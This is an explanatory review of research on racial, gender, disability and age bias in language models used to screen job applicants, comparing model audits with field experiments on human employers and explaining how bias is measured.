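# Do language models have a bias of their own, or do they repeat what people would do?

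## What does each side claim, and what would show it to be right?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and some employers use them to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. Human recruiters often treat equally qualified applicants differently according to race, age or disability, so researchers have tested whether language models do too. They have found differences but disagree about the cause. Some think the models have absorbed human bias from human writing, while others think the way developers build the models creates a new bias.

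In a typical test, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote pairs of candidate profiles for real American job postings. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told a model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should advance to a phone screen. In 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only one of the two candidates. That candidate had the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times.

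The model may have copied employers, who have also favoured White names in field experiments. But none of the thirteen newer models in the same audit significantly favoured White names, and most leaned the other way.

### The two views

According to the copying view, a model's bias reproduces what people in the same position would do. A model learns to predict text that people wrote, including job references, news reports and advice on whom to hire. If employers prefer some applicants to others, that preference affects what they and other people write, and a model that predicts that writing well will learn the preference too. Later training also relies on answers from people, or from other models that learned from people.

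Castilla argues in *AI is reinventing hiring*, an opinion piece from MIT's business school, that algorithms "will simply mirror the inequities" that organisations have not corrected, and that the problem is human rather than technological. Castilla mainly has in mind tools that learn from past hiring decisions. A language model can rate applicants without such a record, from a general description of the task, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. So the view that language models copy people also has to assume that ordinary text carries much the same preferences as hiring records. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, makes a claim of this kind when it says that training data is still the primary source of bias in language models, because large collections of internet text encode stereotypes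 that a candidate's name alone can activate.

Supporters of the separate-bias view accept that models learn from human text, but deny that this settles how a finished model will treat applicants. Developers discard most of the text they collect, then train the model further on examples of how an assistant should answer. Human recruiters go through nothing comparable, so the model's bias could be larger than theirs, smaller, or opposite in direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) makes this case most strongly. It compares ten models before and after the further training and concludes that this training causes most of their sensitivity to race, gender and disability, and that the pattern differs from that of human employers.

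Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue against the copying view on different grounds. They note that biases in models are often stronger than in the training data or in the people who wrote it. Models also prefer text by other models to text by humans, a preference they could hardly have learned from human writing, and they can come to favour some groups over others even when researchers have only just invented the groups. They still believe that models have acquired human biases, but they reject the claim that models only mirror people.

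The answer also matters in practice. Replacing a recruiter with a model changes little about who gets an interview if models copy human bias, and the remedy is then fairer employers or less biased training text. If models have a separate bias, the replacement can change who gets an interview, and developers can alter the result.

### How developers make a model

Few developers publish everything that goes into a model. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the development process step by step.

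The first stage is pretraining. The Olmo developers started from 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting duplicates cut this to 9.7 billion. They then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality and decided how much of each to use, partly by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing their scores. The developers had built their quality-scoring program from examples such as chatbot conversations and answers to questions, so documents that resembled these scored well.

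During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable. After trillions of pieces, the result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but has had little training in following instructions.

A language model learns from a selection of human writing, and that selection is slanted. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that quality filters built on Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Filters can also remove text that people would keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues showed two students a set of sentences weighted towards disputed cases. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that common filters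 flagged.

Post-training, which many researchers call alignment, turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One version of Olmo 3 used about two million prompts at this stage, and other language models wrote many of the answers. Next, in preference training, the model receives two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Human raters can mark the answers, but the Olmo developers often took a large model's answer as the better one and a small model's as the worse, or let a GPT model judge. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded answers that a program could verify or that another model scored highly. The team chose among the finished candidates partly by what it calls a "vibe test".

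Models did much of the writing and judging in Olmo's post-training, so any influence of human recruiters on the finished model is very indirect. The list of prompt sources has categories for mathematics, coding, science, chat and safety, but none for hiring. If post-training changes how the model treats applicants, it probably does so as a side effect of training on other subjects. Gaebler and colleagues similarly warn that post-training, which suppresses openly discriminatory answers, may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

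### What counts as bias

In this debate, bias means a systematic difference in how a person or a model treats equally qualified people because of the group they belong to. A preference for either women or men counts as bias. Economists call nearly the same thing discrimination, which Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, define as "differential treatment of otherwise identical individuals from different social groups".

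Statisticians use the word differently, calling an estimate biased if it misses the true value in one direction on average. A model that overrates every applicant by the same amount is statistically biased, but it still treats equally qualified applicants the same. Conversely, suppose members of one group perform slightly better in a certain job on average, and a model raises the score of every applicant from that group accordingly. Its predictions may become more accurate, but two people with the same résumé now receive different scores because of their group, which is bias in the sense used in this debate. Random inconsistency counts as noise, not bias, if it favours each group equally often.

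Bias also doesn't have to rest on a false belief. Bohren and colleagues distinguish three sources: dislike of a group, an accurate belief about its average performance, and an inaccurate belief about it. In their experiment, employers offered lower wages to American workers than to Indian workers who had done equally well on average. When asked, the employers expected the Americans to do much worse, and they changed their offers after seeing the true averages. An analyst could not have learned the reason for the unequal offers from the offers alone, and one who assumed that the employers knew the true averages would have attributed the offers to dislike. Wang and colleagues likewise leave open whether the models in their study draw accurate or inaccurate inferences from an applicant's group.

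### Measuring bias with matched applications

The standard tool is the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers, each with a randomly assigned name or other identity cue, and count the positive replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) used this method to answer newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers who called back reached a voice mailbox with a greeting by someone of the appropriate race and gender, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, NBER's summary of the study. Because names are assigned at random, the résumés in each group are equally good on average, so a reliable difference in replies must come from the names.

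The experiment is easier to run with a model because the researcher can submit both versions of an application to the same decision-maker. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive replies, in percentage points. Pairs in which both candidates receive the same answer cancel out, so the gap in the opening example is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points.

Such a gap needs careful interpretation, because a cue such as a name may suggest education, income or citizenship as well as group membership. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) presented the same administrator once as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and once as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one. Because the name and the adjective changed together, they then had to test them separately, and found that the adjectives accounted for a good part of the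 difference in estimated salary. They also point out that a model's answers can shift with changes unrelated to identity, such as rewording the request, and can differ even when the request is identical.

The choice of measure matters as much. The discrimination ratio divides one group's rate of positive replies by the other's, so that 1 means equal treatment. Take two invented cases, a selective employer who calls back few applicants and a lenient model that advances most of them:

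| Invented case | Group A | Group B | Callback gap | Discrimination ratio, A to B | Same ratio for rejections, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective employer | 9% | 6% | 3 points | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| Lenient model | 83% | 80% | 3 points | 1.04 | 1.18 |

The employer and the model are equally biased when the gap is measured in percentage points. By the ratio of positive replies, the employer looks far worse, because members of group A get them 1.5 times as often as members of group B. The model shows the larger disparity when rejection rates are compared by ratio instead. The choice of measure can have legal consequences. Under the "four-fifths" rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Gaebler and colleagues describe, a selection rate that is 80% or less of another group's is a warning sign. Group B's rate is 67% of group A's with the employer and 96% with the model.

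The ratio also has an upper limit. If group B succeeds 80% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25 however strong the preference, because group A cannot do better than 100%. A lenient model may therefore look less biased than recruiters because it accepts most people. Percentage points can understate a preference when success rates are low. The gap of 2.12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo nearly equals the 2.1 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found among 108 companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, but the match means little unless the underlying reply rates are also similar. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, report the natural logarithm of the ratio. Equal treatment is then 0, and a ratio of 1.5 becomes +0.41 or −0.41, depending on which group is favoured.

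### Resemblance and origin

The two sides often conflate two questions. The first is whether the model resembles people, meaning that it favours the same group, by a similar amount and in the same pattern. The pattern matters because averages can hide differences between firms. If half of all firms strongly favour men and the other half favour women just as strongly, recruiters as a whole show no gap. A model that treats men and women alike in every job would match that average but resemble hardly any firm. To test for resemblance, researchers need a human baseline, which is a record of how people behave on a comparable task.

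The other question is where a bias comes from. It could be the text that people wrote, the developers' selection of that text, post-training, or experience in use, where a model adjusts to the results of its own earlier choices. Comparing a model with recruiters cannot show which of these is responsible. Researchers have to vary the training text, test invented groups that no text describes, or compare the same model at different stages. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) took the last approach with ten models.

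An answer to one question does not fix the answer to the other. All four combinations are possible:

| | The bias comes from human text | The bias comes from selection, post-training or use |
|---|---|---|
| **It resembles that of today's recruiters** | The text shows managers preferring White applicants, and the model does the same. | The base model has no preference, but post-training gives it one that recruiters happen to share. |
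| **It does not resemble that of today's recruiters** | Decades-old text teaches the model to prefer men for a job in which recruiters now prefer women. | Training against racism leads the model to favour Black applicants where recruiters favour White ones. |

The copying view, in its full form, is right only if a model's bias both resembles what people would do and comes from human text. A close match with human behaviour would not prove copying, because post-training could happen to produce the same bias that recruiters have. Nor would a mismatch with today's recruiters show that developers caused the bias, because the model could have learned it from decades-old text. A bias learned that way fits neither view well, since it came from people but is no longer what people in the same position would do.

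Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct test of where a bias comes from, but base models follow instructions poorly, and those that Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded even to applicants' qualifications. A model that chooses almost at random will show little bias, whatever associations it has learned. If the bias grows after post-training, the training may have created it, or may only have made the model capable of acting on a preference it already had. A bias that changes direction between the two versions would be stronger evidence for the separate-bias view, as would one base model that acquires different biases from different kinds of post-training.

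## How do people treat equally qualified applicants, and which people should count?

Economists have studied how people choose between applicants by sending fictitious applications to employers in hundreds of experiments. The results vary with the country, the employer and the measure, and people may choose differently when they know that nobody will get the job. A model's choices can therefore match those of some people and not others.

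### Race

According to Gao and colleagues, employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called back about 9.7% of applicants with White names and 6.5% of those with Black names. Applicants with White names were therefore about 50% more likely to get a callback.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* describes a much larger experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a White name and the other had a Black name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

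Later papers quote this gap differently. Keita and colleagues give 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues give 1.6 and describe it as the gap within employers and occupations. The original paper reports an average gap of 2.0 points, or 2.1 after adjusting for the applicants' other details. Comparing applicants to the same employer should barely change the average gap, because nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of applications with Black and White names. The original paper also reports a gap of 1.6 points, but for one baseline type of applicant, a man under 40 who lists no club, pronouns or associate degree. Gao and colleagues rely on this lower figure when they conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the human gap.

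*Meta-analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 24 American experiments from 1989 to 2015. Wang and colleagues report its finding that White applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, and its title indicates that the difference did not change over the years. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) combined 306 experiments from 169 studies, with over 900,000 applications, and did find a decline in ethnic discrimination in Europe. The discrimination ratio for Black applicants is 0.64 in this working paper and 0.68 in the version published in 2023, which Wang and colleagues use as their main human baseline.

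| Evidence | Reply rate, White and Black applicants | Gap | Discrimination ratio, Black to White | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago, published 2004 | 9.7% and 6.5% | 3.2 points | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| 24 US experiments, 1989–2015 | varies | varies | 0.74 | −0.31 |
| Experiments in many countries, published 2005–2020 | varies | varies | 0.68 | −0.38 |
| 108 large US companies, published 2022 | 25.1% and 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 | −0.09 |

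On the logarithmic scale, the human bias in the international data is about four times that of the large American companies. A model with a ratio of 0.92 would have the same bias as the companies, but about a quarter of the bias in the international data.

Much of this difference comes from measuring the gap as a share of the reply rate. The companies replied to 24% of all applications, nearly three times the rate in Boston and Chicago, so a similar gap in percentage points was a smaller share of their reply rate. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* cites two other recent American experiments with gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points, close to its own. Those gaps were 23% and 17% of the reply rate for Black applicants, compared with 9% at the large companies. A Canadian experiment suggests that very large employers may also discriminate less than small ones.

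### Gender, disability and age

For gender, the average is close to equal treatment. The published figure from Lippens and colleagues is a ratio of 1.04 in favour of women, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.07. In their working paper, the main estimate showed no reliable difference. An advantage of 4% to 7% appeared only after the researchers removed outliers or corrected for small studies being more likely to be published when their results are striking. Most of that advantage seemed to come from experiments from 2002 to 2010, and it had disappeared in later ones.

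*On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) found a different trend in 85 field experiments from 1976 to 2020. Employers' preference for men in male-dominated and mixed occupations disappeared and, from about 2009, reversed slightly. Their preference for women in female-dominated occupations hardly changed. The two meta-analyses disagree about when women gained an advantage, but neither suggests that employers today generally prefer men. A model that prefers men in all types of occupation would therefore not match their findings.

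Disabled applicants receive 41% fewer positive replies than equally qualified applicants without a disability, a published ratio of 0.59 with an interval from 0.53 to 0.66. The working paper estimated 0.56, with a much wider interval from 0.35 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Ameri and colleagues in which employers showed interest in 26% fewer of the applicants who disclosed a disability, a ratio of 0.74. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter and Chatzitheochari, 2025) reviewed 69 experiments and also found that the effects varied. The human baseline for disability is clearly negative, but its size is uncertain.

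The measured effect of age depends heavily on which employers are in the sample. Lippens and colleagues found that older applicants received about 40% fewer positive replies. At the 108 large American companies, being over 40 lowered an applicant's reply rate by only 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 24%.

### Differences between employers

Some companies discriminated far more than others. After removing the variation due to chance, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* puts the standard deviation of the racial gap across companies at 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the replies that Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for under 5%. Kline, Rose and Walters identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a rule under which only about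 one of the 23 should be a mistake.

The gap was largest among car dealers and related businesses, at about 4 points. Among banks and freight companies, it was about 1 point. Companies that contacted applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment, also had smaller gaps. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), graded 97 of the companies. It estimated that those with the worst grade contacted White applicants 24% more often than Black applicants, compared with 3% more often for those with the best grade.

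The companies differed in how much they favoured White applicants, but the researchers found no evidence that any of them favoured Black applicants. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black applicants. These models therefore differ from the average large employer and, as far as the experiment on companies can show, from every employer in it.

Gender is different, because companies discriminated in both directions. Men and women received almost exactly the same share of replies overall, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. Clothing retailers favoured women by about 6 points, while wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by more than 3. Employers tended to favour women for jobs that involved dealing with customers and men for jobs that required manual skills. A model with no gender gap would resemble the many companies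 whose gap was close to zero, while one that favours women for every job would resemble the clothing retailers but not reproduce the pattern across jobs.

Race and gender also interacted. A female name slightly helped White applicants and slightly hurt Black ones, so the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger among women. A model could reproduce the average gaps for race and for gender without reproducing this interaction.

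### What people do and what they say they would do

Correspondence experiments record what employers do when they believe an applicant is real. In survey experiments, people judge applicants they know are hypothetical. Some of these surveys use recruiters as respondents, and others use students.

Pager and Quillian (2005), in *Walking the Talk?*, compared how employers treated applicants with how the same employers said they would treat them. Young Black and White men, some of whom presented a criminal record, applied for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. Researchers later telephoned the employers and asked how likely they would be to hire a similar applicant. In the survey, the employers were as willing to hire a Black ex-offender as a White one, but they had treated the actual applicants very differently. Employers who said they were more willing to hire ex-offenders had been no more likely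 to call one back.

Some survey experiments have found preferences for women and minorities. In *National Hiring Experiments Reveal 2:1 Faculty Preference for Women on STEM Tenure Track* (2015), Williams and Ceci asked 873 American professors to evaluate hypothetical candidates for assistant professorships in biology, engineering, economics and psychology. The professors preferred women to identically qualified men by about two to one, except for male economists, who showed no preference.

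The Australian government's Behavioural Economics Team found something similar in *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017). More than 2,100 public servants drew up a shortlist for a hypothetical senior position, some with the candidates' names and other identifying details and some without. Those who saw the details were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men. They were also 5.8% more likely to shortlist ethnic minority men and 8.6% more likely to shortlist ethnic minority women.

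It is hard to know how far these preferences would carry over to real vacancies. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought was expected. Professors and public servants also differ from the managers who fill entry-level jobs in shops and garages, and universities and governments may really be trying to hire more women and minorities. The Milwaukee study avoids this second problem because it compared what employers said with what the same employers did, but it concerned only the hiring of ex-offenders.

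A model that favours women or Black applicants may therefore be less unusual than the field experiments suggest. It may have learned how people say they would choose rather than how they do choose, because public writing about hiring probably contains much more advice, policy and opinion than records of which applicants got a call. This would only partly support the view that models repeat what people would do, since answering a survey is different from filling a vacancy.

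### Choosing a human baseline

The right baseline depends on what the comparison is for. An employer who wants to know whether a model will change who gets interviews should compare it with the recruiters it would replace, filling the same jobs in the same country. The pooled ratios are a poor substitute. Of the 306 experiments Lippens and colleagues collected, 196 took place in Europe and only 64 in North America, and their category for Black applicants combines African Americans with people of African origin elsewhere. Wang and colleagues compare these ratios with the choices models make for American occupations. They also list the American estimates, which for race agree in direction with the pooled ratios. But the contrast between models and people is much smaller when the 108 large companies are the baseline.

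Discrimination also varies with the country, the job market and the kind of decision. Ethnic discrimination is high in France and Sweden and low in Germany, according to IZA World of Labor, and Lippens argues that discrimination typically intensifies when jobs are scarce. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) combined experiments on employers and landlords and found that the racial gap in positive replies was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting.

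Even the field experiments do not measure purely human choices. Of the 108 large companies, 83 took applications through an outside provider's website, and such providers often advertise automated screening. The racial gap varied much less between providers than between companies, so this software probably explains little of the difference between employers, though it could still have affected the average gap. The experiments also stop at the first reply, so they can miss bias that appears in interviews or final offers. A model that picks one of two candidates for the job makes a later decision than a recruiter who decides whether to phone someone.

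For someone who wants to know whether a model has absorbed human preferences, the fairest comparison would give people and models the same applications and the same instructions. The model receives a written description of hypothetical applicants and usually has no business to run or colleagues to please, so it is closer to a survey respondent than to a recruiter. Field results would still be necessary to show whether the people or the models choose as employers do when a job is at stake.

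## Do models make the same hiring choices as people?

Unlike employers, recent language models mostly do not favour White applicants, and many slightly favour Black ones. On gender, their average choices are closer to those of employers, who now treat men and women almost equally. The audits disagree about much else, partly because the same model can favour women when choosing whom to call back and men when estimating a salary.

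### Callbacks by race

Gao and colleagues offer the closest comparison with the field experiments, because they followed the design that Kline, Rose and Walters used at 108 large American companies. They took 6,007 entry-level job postings from a similar range of companies, made up four pairs of candidates for each posting, and tested fourteen models from eight developers. The models date from May 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo) to April 2026 (GLM-5.1).

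GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Seven of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and each of these results is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two others also favoured Black names, by about 0.4 points, but in a test of fourteen models one such result could easily arise by chance. The remaining four had no reliable gap.

The models advanced between 13% and 91% of candidates, so the table below compares them with employers by ratio as well as in percentage points. The models' reply rates are approximate because Gao and colleagues give each model's overall rate only to the nearest per cent.

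| Decision-maker | Positive replies, White and Black names | Gap in favour of White names | Discrimination ratio, Black to White | Odds ratio, Black to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago employers, published 2004 | 9.7% and 6.5% | 3.2 points | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 108 large US companies, published 2022 | 25.1% and 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 92.1% and 89.9% | 2.1 points | 0.98 | 0.77 |
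| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 24.8% and 25.2% | −0.4 points | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 40.5% and 43.5% | −3.0 points | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 77.9% and 78.1% | −0.1 points | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 64.2% and 65.8% | −1.6 points | 1.02 | 1.07 |

GPT-3.5-turbo looks less biased than the large companies when measured by the discrimination ratio, but only because it advanced nearly everyone. It rejected about 27% more candidates with Black names than with White names, while the companies rejected 3% more.

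The odds ratio in the last column avoids this problem because it compares how many positive replies each group received per rejection. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 11.6 candidates with White names for each one it rejected, and about 8.9 with Black names, which gives a ratio of 0.77. On this measure, the model was more racially biased than the average large company but less so than the employers in Boston and Chicago, which puts it well within the range that researchers have found among people.

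The newer models fall outside that range or at its edge. Measured by odds ratio, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names about as strongly as the large companies favoured White ones. The other twelve models had odds ratios between 1.01 and 1.07, which is closer to equal treatment than the average company. The models with no reliable gap resemble the companies that discriminated least.

Names can change individual decisions even when the average gap is small. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, advanced only 13% of candidates. In more than 40% of the cases where it advanced the candidate with the White name, it rejected the otherwise identical candidate with the Black name. It did the opposite about as often, so the overall gap was only 0.16 points. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which should remove most random variation. The particular names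 therefore probably did affect the answers, but as noise rather than bias, since they didn't consistently help either race.

### Callbacks by gender

In the same audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve newer models given the gender test favoured women, and the other two had no reliable gap.

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, had the largest gap, favouring women by 5.8 percentage points. It advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 1.26. This difference is large because the model advanced only a quarter of all candidates. Clothing retailers in the experiment on large companies favoured women by a similar number of points. For the other eleven newer models, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.05. The field experiments that Lippens and colleagues combined gave an average ratio of 1.04, so most of these models are close to the average employer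 on gender.

Models and people may match only on average, since employers' preferences varied from job to job and Gao and colleagues do not break their results down by occupation.

They report that models favouring White names also tend to favour men, and suggest that one kind of post-training may have shifted both preferences together. Their own figures provide little support for this. The correlation is about 0.3 across all thirteen models, but close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the strongest preference for women but no reliable racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names and only a small one for women.

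### Did the bias reverse after 2023?

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation for the change, which they did not test. They propose that the 2023 model reproduced a preference for White names that it had learned from human text. Post-training then overcorrected this preference in later models, and better post-training has since brought them closer to equal treatment.

The proposed sequence fits OpenAI's models, which went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to favouring neither. It fits the other models less well, because GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest, has no reliable racial preference.

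A bigger difficulty is that GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the audit from before 2024, and other researchers got different results from models of that age. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview for each of 801 applicants, and they made eight versions of each application by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. Eight models, six of them released in 2023, then rated every version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

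The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, although these differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. Like the other models, GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities here, but it favoured White men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

Gaebler and colleagues then varied the test on GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, and told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The preference for women and minorities remained each time.

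An and colleagues obtained a third pattern. In their own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they describe about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned work experience, education, skills and names. Five models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced these differences from the average score of a White man:

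| Group | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.22 |
| White men | 0 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

These differences are tiny on a scale of 100, but they matter more to applicants close to a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, the chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women and 1.4 percentage points lower for Black men, which means Black men would pass about 4% less often. At the large companies, the penalty for a Black name was about 8%.

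An audit that compared only Black and White applicants would have missed most of this, because the high scores of Black women nearly cancel the low scores of Black men. At the large companies, a Black name hurt women more than men, whereas in GPT-3.5 Turbo it lowered men's scores and raised women's. An and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned stereotypes from internet text, and that developers may have overcorrected when trying to remove bias, but they did not test either explanation.

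GPT-3.5 favoured men in one audit and women in two others. OpenAI released several versions of it, and the three teams may not have used the same one. Even so, a model's release year cannot be the main reason why audits disagree. The task must matter too, and Gao and colleagues used an unusually bare one. They gave the models a company, a job title, a place and a date rather than a full advertisement, and required an immediate "yes" or "no". They also switched off the GPT-5 family's ability to reason before answering.

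They also gave every model the same instructions, so small gaps may depend on the wording. Keita and colleagues cite a study by An and others (2024) in which the acceptance rate shifted across 820 versions of a request for a hiring email. Most of the models from the big American developers were smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

### Whom to hire and what to pay

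Asking a model for a different kind of answer can reverse the result. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on 120 real résumés under different names. In separate requests, the researchers asked each model how qualified the candidate was, whether it would hire them, and what salary it would offer. The models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2.

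Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay difference was small, under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries. Whether most of these models appear to favour women or men therefore depends on whether a study tests hiring or pay.

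Keita and colleagues found a similar pay difference in a larger study. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. The difference appeared in every racial group and remained when the researchers repeated the analysis in 48 different ways. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

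One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, estimated on average $899 more for a man than for a woman when acting as a recruiter. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the same model was 1.85 points more likely to advance women than men.

Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that a model may overcompensate when a question puts it at obvious risk of giving a biased answer. Whether to hire a woman is such a question. A salary estimate may seem more like a question of fact. Men earn more than women on average, and a model that has learned this from text could estimate a higher salary for a man. It would then be repeating a fact about the labour market, and not necessarily how employers choose between two equal candidates. Neither team tested this explanation.

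Models can also describe men and women differently even when they recommend similar jobs to both. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues asked GPT-5 to suggest occupations for Italian graduates under 35 and to describe ideal candidates. The suggested job titles did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives used for candidates did, and 71% of the ideal candidates were men.

When a model compares two candidates side by side, it has to pick one. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV, and all of them favoured women. A model that judges candidates one at a time can advance both or neither, as happened with most pairs in the audit by Gao and colleagues. A weak preference may therefore show up more often in a forced choice.

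### Names and other identity cues

Audits also differ in how they indicate an applicant's group. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the candidates' descriptions changed along with their names, titles and pronouns, so the full salary difference overstates the effect of gender itself.

To separate the two, the researchers varied the identity details and the descriptions independently in 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. The descriptions associated with men raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the identity details had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the total difference. The models were therefore biased by the definition used here, but less consistently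 than the first result suggests.

Pronouns can have a stronger effect than names. In two of the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested, the pay gap between men and women was about twice as large when a neutral name came with pronouns as when the name suggested a gender. A stated pronoun leaves less doubt about gender, but it may also hint at the applicant's age or politics.

A model that does not penalise Black names may still penalise other signs of being Black. Keita and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and others (2024) in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. They also cite an experiment by Glazko and others (2024) in which GPT-4 ranked applicants lower if they listed awards related to disability. Field experiments on disabled applicants found a bias in the same direction, although a lower ranking is hard to compare with a lower reply rate.

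The surrounding text can matter as much as the cue. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic context to the hiring task produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, several times the largest racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

### Models that rank résumés

Much of the belief that language models favour White applicants comes from tests of a different kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description, without the model ever being prompted to choose whom to hire.

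The researchers used over 500 résumés and job descriptions from nine occupations, and added names associated with Black and White men and women. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the statistical tests and Black names in 8.6%, according to a summary by Pin, a recruitment company. Black men's names never had the advantage over White men's. Keita and colleagues report that women's names had the advantage in 11.1% of cases.

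The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which the preference for White names was statistically reliable. It does not mean that White applicants were 85% more likely to be selected, or that the preference was large. With over three million comparisons between résumés and jobs, even a slight difference in the rankings could be statistically reliable.

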